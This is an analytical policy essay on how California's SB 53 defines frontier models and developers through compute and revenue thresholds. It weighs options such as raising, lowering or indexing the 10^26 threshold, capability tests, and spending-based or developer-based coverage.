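The California Department of Technology took public input for its first review through an online form. The form had a section for each of the three definitions and one for optional comments. Anyone could fill it in, including people not representing an organisation. The Department also offered information sessions on how to submit input and set up a mailing list. It said it would review only input submitted through the form before 1 June 2026.

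In the form's privacy notice, the Department asks people to leave out confidential or proprietary information and warns that it may publish all the responses with the senders' names. If it does, legislators could compare the Department's recommendations with what each company asked for. But most leading developers keep their total training compute secret, so this request in effect excludes the figures that matter most to the definition of a frontier model. Developers could still explain how they count operations, or which rule they would find easiest to apply.

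The June date applies to submissions. SB 53 requires the Department to assess "recent evidence and developments" and does not stop it from doing its own research up to the day it files. It has reason to do so, because much of what changed California's debate about AI in 2026 happened after that date. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents. These events bear more on how strong the law's duties are than on whom they cover, since OpenAI is a large frontier developer on any reading of the definitions.

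On 7 August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed no filing for the review. As of 4 December, neither the report nor the responses appear to be public. The Department has until 1 January, so it isn't late.

### The Governor's expert group

While the Department worked on its review, Governor Newsom started a second process under the Department's parent body, the Government Operations Agency. On 18 September he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which convened a group of experts and sped up two new laws on AI auditors. According to Mondaq, the order gave the Agency until 16 November to make recommendations on four subjects:

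- placing independent verification organisations, a class of state-approved private auditors, on site at frontier developers
- having them verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify
- wider incident reporting, to cover loss of control

The Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as the four experts the Agency consulted. It presents three groups of proposals, on mandatory standards with independent testing, on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns,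 and on a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of the proposals concerns SB 53's definitions.

The Agency's report seems to address one definition, that of a large frontier developer, judging by reactions that Newsom's office collected the next day in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed that "significant investment in AI R&D" should be enough to qualify a company, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, praised the report for "fixing scoping in existing state laws". Both are short statements from supporters, and neither gives an amount, so "significant" could mean $50 million or $5 billion.

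If AVERI described the proposal correctly, the Department's parent agency took a position on the third definition about six weeks before the Department's deadline. The Department doesn't have to agree with the proposal but can count it as input from a governmental entity. It must also weigh factors the executive order did not mention, such as how easily outsiders can check a definition. Spending on research is harder to verify than revenue, because companies have some freedom in what they call research.

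The proposals would also make the definitions matter more. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a company covered by mistake has to do some extra paperwork. Under the proposals, it could also face resident auditors and shutdown orders, which a company left out by mistake would avoid. The public accounts differ on who would face the new duties. Newsom's office announced "baseline standards for all AI developers", while UA.News describes rules for major developers of advanced models. Any bill would have to settle this, and SB 53's three definitions are the obvious place to start. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, with Marta Ziosi among its authors, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

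According to CalMatters, the group also has a smaller proposal, which would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. These figures would not measure the total computing used for a single model, but they could help later reviews by giving the state regular data from inside the companies, which it now lacks.

### Who will receive the first report

The Department answers to the Governor, but SB 53 requires it to send its report to the Legislature. In November 2026, Californians elected all 80 members of the Assembly, half of the 40 senators, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra. Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027, three days after the report is due, so his administration will write the recommendations and Becerra will sign or veto any resulting bill.

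In a statement that the Governor of California reprinted, Becerra promised to work with the Legislature from January to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. He did not mention the definitions, though he said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought it very possible that such legislation could pass early in 2027.

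This improves the chances of a recommendation that might otherwise have found no sponsor. Legislators could easily ignore a bill that only changed a number, but a large AI bill needs definitions anyway, and a report filed by 1 January would reach the people drafting it in time. But legislators who want a strong bill passed by spring may copy the existing definitions to avoid a new argument.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, may not be in the Legislature to help. He spent 2026 running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, and the winner leaves for Washington at the start of January. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported his February prediction that outside audits, which SB 53 had dropped, might return under the next governor, but they returned sooner, in Newsom's recommendations.

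### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

When Newsom signed SB 53, few models met the definition of a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above 10^26 operations by projecting total spending on computation for AI training and how developers will divide it among models of different sizes. It predicts, with 90 per cent confidence, between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028. If "a few" meant four models in October 2025, steady growth to that range would put the total at roughly 10 to 16 by the end of 2026. This is only an interpolation, but it suggests that the first review comes while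 the group is still small and before its largest increase.

SB 53 places its duties on developers, and there are fewer developers than frontier models because one developer can release several in a year. Sixteen models might come from six or seven developers.

Every such count depends on estimates, because few leading developers publish how much computation they use in training. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training computation from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training computation was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

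Without the number of parameters and tokens, analysts work from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed that the run achieves in practice:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{operations per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Even if the true total were half that, the model would still exceed the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. With 30,000 chips, the total is 9.3 × 10^25 at 40 per cent utilisation and 1.05 × 10^26 at 45 per cent. Outsiders rarely know utilisation that precisely, so they can identify the largest models fairly reliably but can only guess about those near the threshold.

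SB 53 has produced one new piece of evidence, because a company that publishes a safety framework expressly to comply with the law effectively admits that it has begun training a model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic published one in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. A missing framework is ambiguous, since the company might have trained only smaller models, earned less than $500 million or broken the law.

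### Larger runs and more efficient methods

The computation used to train frontier AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Sevilla and Roldán (2024) of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times California's threshold. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from there, they would reach about 5.6 × 10^27 operations by January 2027, more than fifty times the threshold.

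Growth in training compute need not be that smooth. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its August 2025 flagship, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. OpenAI had found it could improve results more cheaply through extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch AI forecast that growth would probably resume once developers had scaled up the new method too.

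The example matters for SB 53 even if the forecast was right. If GPT-5's total was below 10^26 operations, one of the strongest models in the world was not a frontier model under California's definition. OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer because of its earlier model, but the law would not have required it to publish a transparency report on GPT-5.

Better methods reduce the computation a developer needs for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy halved about every eight months, so each year a developer needs slightly more than a third as much as the year before. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a result that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would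 take about 3.3 × 10^25 in January 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2028.

That rate is uncertain. The study's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives between 1.9 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations after one year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. Its figure matches a 2020 OpenAI estimate, which covered image recognition between 2012 and 2019 and so is weak evidence about language models in 2026.

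In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together with others from the literature, these innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, while earlier work had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The field can make that switch only once, so efficiency may not keep improving at the past rate. Smaller developers also gain less from such changes than the average suggests.

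Even if efficiency improves more slowly, the two trends would justify opposite changes to the threshold. The table starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2026. In the middle column, the threshold rises fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs. In the last column, it falls so that it keeps covering models of the same capability.

| January | Keeps pace with the largest runs | Keeps covering the same capability |
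|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

After two years the figures differ by a factor of 225. More precise estimates would narrow the range within each column, but the Department's choice of column would still depend on how it interprets "frontier".

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, about twice as many as with more than 10^26. A threshold that moved with the largest training run, covering every model within a factor of ten of it, would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. A threshold that fell as training became more efficient would therefore give the state many more companies to supervise each year, most of them behind the leaders.

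Keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations is a compromise between the columns. It covers more and more models that are no longer leading, but gradually stops covering new models that match the capabilities of early 2026.

### Capable models below the threshold

Three developments affect how well the total compute used to train a model indicates what it can do: reinforcement learning, distillation and the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

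Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about 1 per cent for training after the first run soon went out of date. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, later reported using about 147,000 chip-hours for the further training that produced its reasoning model R1, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for the model it started from. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computation as the first run.

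Those shares can determine whether a model crosses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model whose first training run took 7 × 10^25 operations would total 7.4 × 10^25 with R1's share of reinforcement learning and 1.4 × 10^26 with Grok 4's. A definition that counted only the first run would have missed little in 2024 but could miss half the total for a model like Grok 4. SB 53 counts later training too, and that broader count has become more useful since the Legislature wrote it, but harder for outsiders to estimate.

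SB 53's total excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and often do better the longer they work. A user with a large budget can therefore get stronger results from a model below the threshold, and the developer's training records would not reflect this.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek tested it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen series. The copy given extensive reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent on a demanding mathematics competition for American high-school students. The other, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the stronger model, R1, scored 72.6 per cent. R1 is about 20 times as large and scored 79.8 per cent.

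The student needed very little computation to catch up. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption, since lengths vary widely), one pass through them would take about 7.7 × 10^20 operations:

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20}$$

Qwen's initial training on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so distillation added roughly 0.02 per cent. The finished student is still far below California's threshold. Nobody could tell from a count of its operations that it had learned from a much larger model.

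A mathematics competition is a narrow test, and a student model that does well on it may lag behind its teacher on other tasks. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it spreads existing abilities more readily than it creates new ones, but it can spread them to companies that SB 53 does not cover. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but if the claim is right, a closed model's developer can't fully control who distills it.

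Open-weight models are the easiest to check against the threshold because anyone can see how many parameters they have, and their developers often publish the number of training tokens. The table applies the standard formula to the initial training of four such models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
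| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0% |

The three Chinese models were released later than Llama and outperformed it on many tests, though they used about a tenth of the computation. They are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token and so do much less arithmetic than their full size suggests. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind on its index of benchmark results. If that estimate was roughly right, a model could be close to the frontier in ability with a few per cent of the computation that SB 53 sets as the threshold for a frontier model.

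DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. If the computation used to train DeepSeek's later models grew fivefold a year from then, it would pass 10^26 operations in early 2027, soon after the first report is due. U.S. restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips could delay that.

A model trained with little computation can still be risky, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out with DeepSeek's models. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, found in September 2025 that one of them complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). The American models it tested for comparison complied with 8 per cent. The result shows that the DeepSeek model's safeguards were weak, not that it could cause catastrophic harm. A model that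 readily answers questions about weapons is a catastrophic risk only if its answers are good enough to help someone cause such harm, and the Center also found DeepSeek's models less capable than the best American ones.

Differences in safeguards matter less when comparing open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. It is more useful to ask what these models can do without safeguards. Evidence from 2025 suggests that some models below the threshold were approaching the leading models in general ability, but that alone does not establish that they could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. To recommend a lower threshold on grounds of danger, the Department would need test results on dangerous abilities like this one, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to produce them for models below 10^26 operations.

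### Testing the $500 million threshold

Under the statute, the definition of a large frontier developer is meant to cover "well-resourced" companies. Safe Superintelligence is a difficult case for a revenue test. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two others in June 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In April 2025 it raised money at a valuation of $32 billion. By late that year Sutskever put the total raised at $3 billion, but the company had no product and no known sales.

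At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million per run, $3 billion would rent enough chips for more than 40 training runs of 10^26 operations. The company has not published its training totals, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a frontier developer. Even if it is, and although it is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, it would not meet the definition of a large frontier developer as long as its revenue stays below $500 million.

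SB 53 would then require very little of the company beyond reporting critical safety incidents. It plans no early releases, so it would not have to file transparency reports for now. The revenue test would also exempt it from publishing a safety framework and from sending summaries of risks from internal use to the state, though those summaries matter most for a laboratory that keeps all its work internal.

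The revenue test does not reliably identify startups that lack money, because the best-funded AI laboratories do not depend on sales. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the committee first added a revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The best defence of the test is that it protects companies with few staff, and a laboratory with a few dozen researchers would notice the work of writing and updating a framework. But a laboratory that size with $3 billion can pay for a compliance officer.

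Other measures would classify Safe Superintelligence differently. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would have treated a company as large enough if it met at least two of four tests: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, or more than $500 million a year in AI revenue. Safe Superintelligence would meet the first two. The FRONTIER Act's July definition would exempt it even if it spent $1 billion, because that bill also requires $50 million in revenue.

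xAI is the opposite case, a developer whose revenue comes mainly from other businesses. It merged with the social network X in March 2025, and Musk's SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX had revenue of roughly $15 billion in 2025, mostly from launches and satellite internet. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so xAI would be a large frontier developer even if it had never sold an AI product.

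Counting a parent company's revenue fits the aim, because the parent can pay for both training and compliance. But an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. Alphabet and Nvidia, which each have revenue far above $100 billion a year, reportedly invested in Safe Superintelligence in 2025. A minority stake does not make them affiliates, so none of their revenue counts. Two laboratories with equally rich backers could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold if only one backer owns a majority.

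The test also lags behind revenue growth. A laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 could release its most powerful model in 2027 while subject only to the lighter duties.

Cheaper training will create a different problem, because companies with less advanced models could have the same duties as the leading laboratories. If the price of computation keeps halving every 2.1 years, a run of 10^26 operations will cost about $10 million by 2030. A supermarket chain with $30 billion in sales could then train a general model of that size for planning and customer service, and it would have those duties even though its model might be years behind. The revenue test would be working as intended, since the chain is well-resourced, and raising the threshold from $500 million to $5 billion would not exclude it. To do that, the Legislature would have to change the definition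 of a frontier model or a frontier developer.

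## What the Department could recommend

The Department can recommend leaving the three definitions alone, changing a number in them, or replacing what they measure. The responses to the California Department of Technology's call for input do not appear to be public yet, so the positions below come from what companies, scholars and think tanks have published elsewhere.

The table rates eight options. "Foresight" means a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it. "Fit" means how well an option matches the aims in section 22757.14, which are to cover models at the frontier, developers at the frontier, and well-resourced frontier developers. The ratings are rough, and careful drafting could improve some of them.

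| Option | Foresight | Simplicity | Outside verification | Fit with the aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^26 and $500 million | Good | Good | Fair | Fair, and worse each year |
| Raise 10^26 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Lower 10^26 | Good | Good | Fair | Poor, unless "frontier" means "dangerous" |
| One tenth of the largest known run | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Capability test | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
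| AI spending in place of revenue | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Coverage by developer, not model | Good | Fair | Fair | Good for developers, poor for models |
| Computation or capability, with revenue or spending | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |

### Keeping, raising or lowering 10^26

Developers already know the current thresholds and have planned around them. The Reason Foundation says their scope is clear and narrow, at least for now. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it similarly called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

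The usual complaint about a fixed threshold is that it covers more models every year. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Falling prices are part of the reason. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that a training run of that size would cost about $31 million in 2029, down from $155 million in 2024. The price is clearly falling, but the 2024 figure is uncertain, since Heim and Koessler put it at less than half that amount.

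Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Under SB 53 as it stands, that burden is light for those below the revenue threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. As long as the duties are of this kind, a threshold that covers too many models does limited harm.

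A fixed threshold also misses capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by the state's own experts, names eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, and SB 53 would exclude at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took just under 10^26 operations and cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B each took a few per cent of the threshold, by the standard formula for training compute.

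To cover all three, the Legislature would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24, roughly a thirtieth of the present figure. That would also cover many ordinary models. Kumar and Manning forecast that even a threshold of 10^25 would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028 as the present one. Critics who say that 10^26 misses dangerous models therefore tend to propose a different measure rather than a lower threshold.

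Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would add little counting work for companies that sell in the European Union, because they must already estimate their models' training compute. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the rebuttal process there, so a developer would still have duties in California for a weak model that the European Commission had released from the EU's extra duties.

The Department could instead keep the threshold and change what counts towards it. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) suggests that the total for a distilled model may need to include the computation used to train its teacher model. Under that rule, a student model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations on the answers of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed the threshold. The rule would stop a developer from training a large model privately and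 releasing only a small copy with much the same abilities. Curl concedes that it would be hard to apply, because a company that distils somebody else's model usually doesn't know how much computation was used to train it.

New York tried a narrower version. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. That floor was probably too high to cover many distilled models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the 3.5 × 10^24 operations in the example above cost about $2.5 million. New York removed the clause in March 2026.

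Raising the threshold best fits the reading of "frontier" as a moving group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a figure meant to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. But models already in use would lose their coverage. A threshold of 10^27 would exclude Grok 4, if Epoch AI's estimate that its training used 5 × 10^26 operations is right.

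The Legislature could solve most of this by defining a frontier model as one that exceeds the threshold in force when its training began. A model begun in 2026 with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would stay covered after the threshold rose, while a similar model begun in 2029 under the higher threshold would not be covered. Treating two equally capable models differently is hard to defend if the concern is danger. But the rule would preserve duties that the developer has already planned for, and it would prevent a new threshold from changing a model's status halfway through training.

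### A threshold tied to the largest run

A relative threshold would rise without a new bill each time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning describe a rule that covers any model trained in the next three months that exceeds the largest existing model or is within a set distance of it. They measure this distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so half an order is a factor of about 3.2.

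| Distance from the largest run | Threshold if the largest run is 5 × 10^26 | Threshold if it is 2 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| One order | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| One and a half orders | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

The middle row sets the threshold at one tenth of the largest run. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. In January a developer begins training a model that will take 8 × 10^25 operations by June, and it expects SB 53 to cover the model. In March a competitor finishes a run of 2 × 10^27, and at the next quarterly update the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26. By June the developer's model is well below the threshold, and the developer has prepared a transparency report that it no longer owes, which it could not have known in January.

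A relative threshold can only rise, because the largest training run to date can only get larger. A competitor's run therefore can't impose new duties on a developer that starts below the threshold. A developer that starts above it can't be sure of staying above it, but at worst it will do some unnecessary preparation. Uncertainty, the standard objection to a relative threshold, is therefore a weaker objection than it looks.

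A more serious problem is that companies can keep their training compute secret. The figure of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 is an outside estimate. If the true total were half that, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^25, and the 8 × 10^25 model would be above it. If the total were double, the threshold would be 10^26, and the same model would be below it. A company could also exempt its own smaller models from the law by exaggerating its compute, since claiming a run of 10^28 operations would raise the threshold to 10^27.

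An annual figure would help with both problems. The Department could collect developers' totals in confidence and publish one number each January that would apply to every run begun that year. *Kugler* allows formulas that depend on outside events, so the Legislature could probably adopt this in a single statute. But SB 53 gives the Department no right to demand the totals, and without them it would have to guess at a legally binding number.

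### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would measure something much closer to what the law is about. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad suite of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Under the Frontier Model Forum's version, a model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

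Suppose the best model of January 2026 scored 60 on such a suite and the best of January 2027 scores 80. A new model scoring 65 is at the frontier, because it beats last year's best. If the top score had risen only to 62, probably few new models would score above 60. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that this is a weakness, since a slowdown leaves very few systems in scope and a sudden advance brings in many. It also notes that tests of general ability miss specialised systems, but SB 53 wouldn't reach those anyway because it covers only foundation models.

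The trade groups that opposed SB 53 wanted something of this kind. One of them, Chamber of Progress, warned that using computing costs to identify risky models could include too many, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. California can't direct that body, but if Congress adopted such a definition, the Department's duty to align would apply.

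In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan give a good reason for caution. They argue that if dangerous abilities bring a company under the law, the company has an incentive not to look for them. They consider this especially harmful because the public relies on the large developers for most of what it knows about these risks. They also point out that dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure but the law would already need to apply.

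Companies have less incentive to hide good results on tests of general ability. They advertise high scores in mathematics and programming, and few would hide one to avoid writing a safety framework. Outsiders can also repeat many of these tests on a released model. But the tests that are hardest to evade are also the least related to catastrophic risk, because a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon.

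With either kind of test, a developer can't be sure before training whether its model will meet the definition, although it can forecast the results from smaller versions. Somebody must also choose the tests, replace them when every model passes, and settle disputes. The Department has no staff for this. Newsom's experts propose that the Legislature approve a class of independent auditors, who could do the testing, but these auditors don't exist yet.

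### Spending instead of revenue

A simpler alternative to the revenue threshold would be to define a large frontier developer by how much it spends on AI development instead of how much it earns. Safe Superintelligence could then qualify, and the supermarket chain with a $10 million model would not.

Legislators have several versions to choose from:

- Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 suggested research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year as an alternative to revenue.
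- New York's original RAISE Act covered a developer that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, as Gluck explains.
- Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not passed, would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation.

AVERI's comments suggest that the Government Operations Agency now favours a spending test as well.

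A spending test needs an accounting rule. Suppose a laboratory buys $900 million of chips that will last three years and spends another $300 million a year on salaries and electricity. If the law counts cash, the laboratory's first-year spending is $1.2 billion, which passes a $1 billion threshold. If the law spreads the cost of the chips over their life, the total is $600 million a year, which falls below the threshold. A test limited to computing would be easier to audit, because cloud bills and chip orders leave a clear record, but it would omit researchers' salaries.

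Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, and it could do the same with spending.

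A spending test would be harder for outsiders to verify than a revenue test mainly for listed companies, which report revenue more consistently than AI spending. Outsiders can't readily see either figure for a private laboratory. A spending test can apply sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year "or plans to spend" that much in the current one, which would avoid the lag in SB 53's revenue test.

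The cost would fall on well-funded startups, but a startup that can spend $1 billion a year on research can afford to write a safety framework.

### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make spending the main test for the whole law. Under their entity-based approach, a company above the spending threshold has duties covering all its risky activities, regardless of the size of any one model. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. The report by Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors lists his present employer as OpenAI, which either approach would cover.

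Ball and Ramakrishnan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning models. In September 2024 the company released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at programming. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models crossed 10^26 operations. A test based on the developer would still have covered those models.

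It would also reduce the need to count operations correctly, which they expect to become harder. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved point, and a rule must specify whether to count the repeated work twice. If models go on learning after release, the computing used to serve customers might count as training. And if a covered model discovers how to build a more efficient successor, the successor could fall below the threshold.

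Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A laboratory might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models that work together. Rules that apply to individual models above a certain size cover these cases poorly or not at all.

For California, the most persuasive argument is that a threshold based on the developer should need updating much less often. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Less frequent updates matter more in a state where each one requires a bill than in a place where an agency can act alone. A dollar threshold will still become outdated, since $1 billion may become an ordinary AI budget, but that should take longer than it takes the largest training run to grow tenfold.

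The approach is hard to fit into SB 53 by changing definitions alone. The Department could recommend defining a frontier developer by spending, but the statute also needs a definition of frontier models. If that definition covered every foundation model a frontier developer trains, OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report for each small experiment it released. If the definition kept the 10^26 test, it would again exclude o3-mini. The law also defines catastrophic risks as risks from frontier models, so a stolen training method would remain outside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would solve this by replacing reports on each new model with regular reports on everything a company is training, storing or deploying. That would change developers' duties, which the annual review doesn't cover.

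They take seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the leaders, which a high spending threshold would miss. They reply that the leaders will still need their own rules because the most advanced systems will pose particular risks, but they admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies. A state worried about a cheap, dangerous model would therefore get less from their approach than from SB 53, which at least covers small companies once they use more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

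Curl proposes a milder version for companies that build on other people's models. He would count all the computation behind a model but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He worries that Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer service. SB 53 probably prevents this already, because a company's status depends on its own computation. For the same reason, though, a company could build a powerful product on a downloaded frontier model and have no duties. The "substantial AI development business" test would close that gap only if the Legislature also removed the requirement about the company's own computation.

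### If California acts alone

New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too. New York's original threshold combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments replaced the cost test with California's language, and Illinois' SB 315 uses the same definition. All three states therefore start from 10^26 operations. The Reason Foundation's description of New York as an outlier, with its cost tests and its clause on smaller models, was accurate when published but is now out of date.

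The three states still impose different duties on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that New York requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois, unlike California, requires outside evaluation. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

Suppose California alone raised its threshold to 10^27 operations. A developer with $2 billion in revenue, whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, would no longer be covered by SB 53. It would still need a safety framework under New York's law and outside evaluators under Illinois's, so it would have almost as much compliance work. California would stop receiving the developer's incident reports and its summaries of risks from internal use. The developer's safety staff would also lose SB 53's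 protection against retaliation, which New York's law would not replace.

If California lowered the threshold and other states did not, the change would still take full effect. At a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations, a developer that trained a model with 7 × 10^25 would have duties in California but not in the other states. Similarly, a spending test would make a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence a large developer only in California, if it trains a frontier model.

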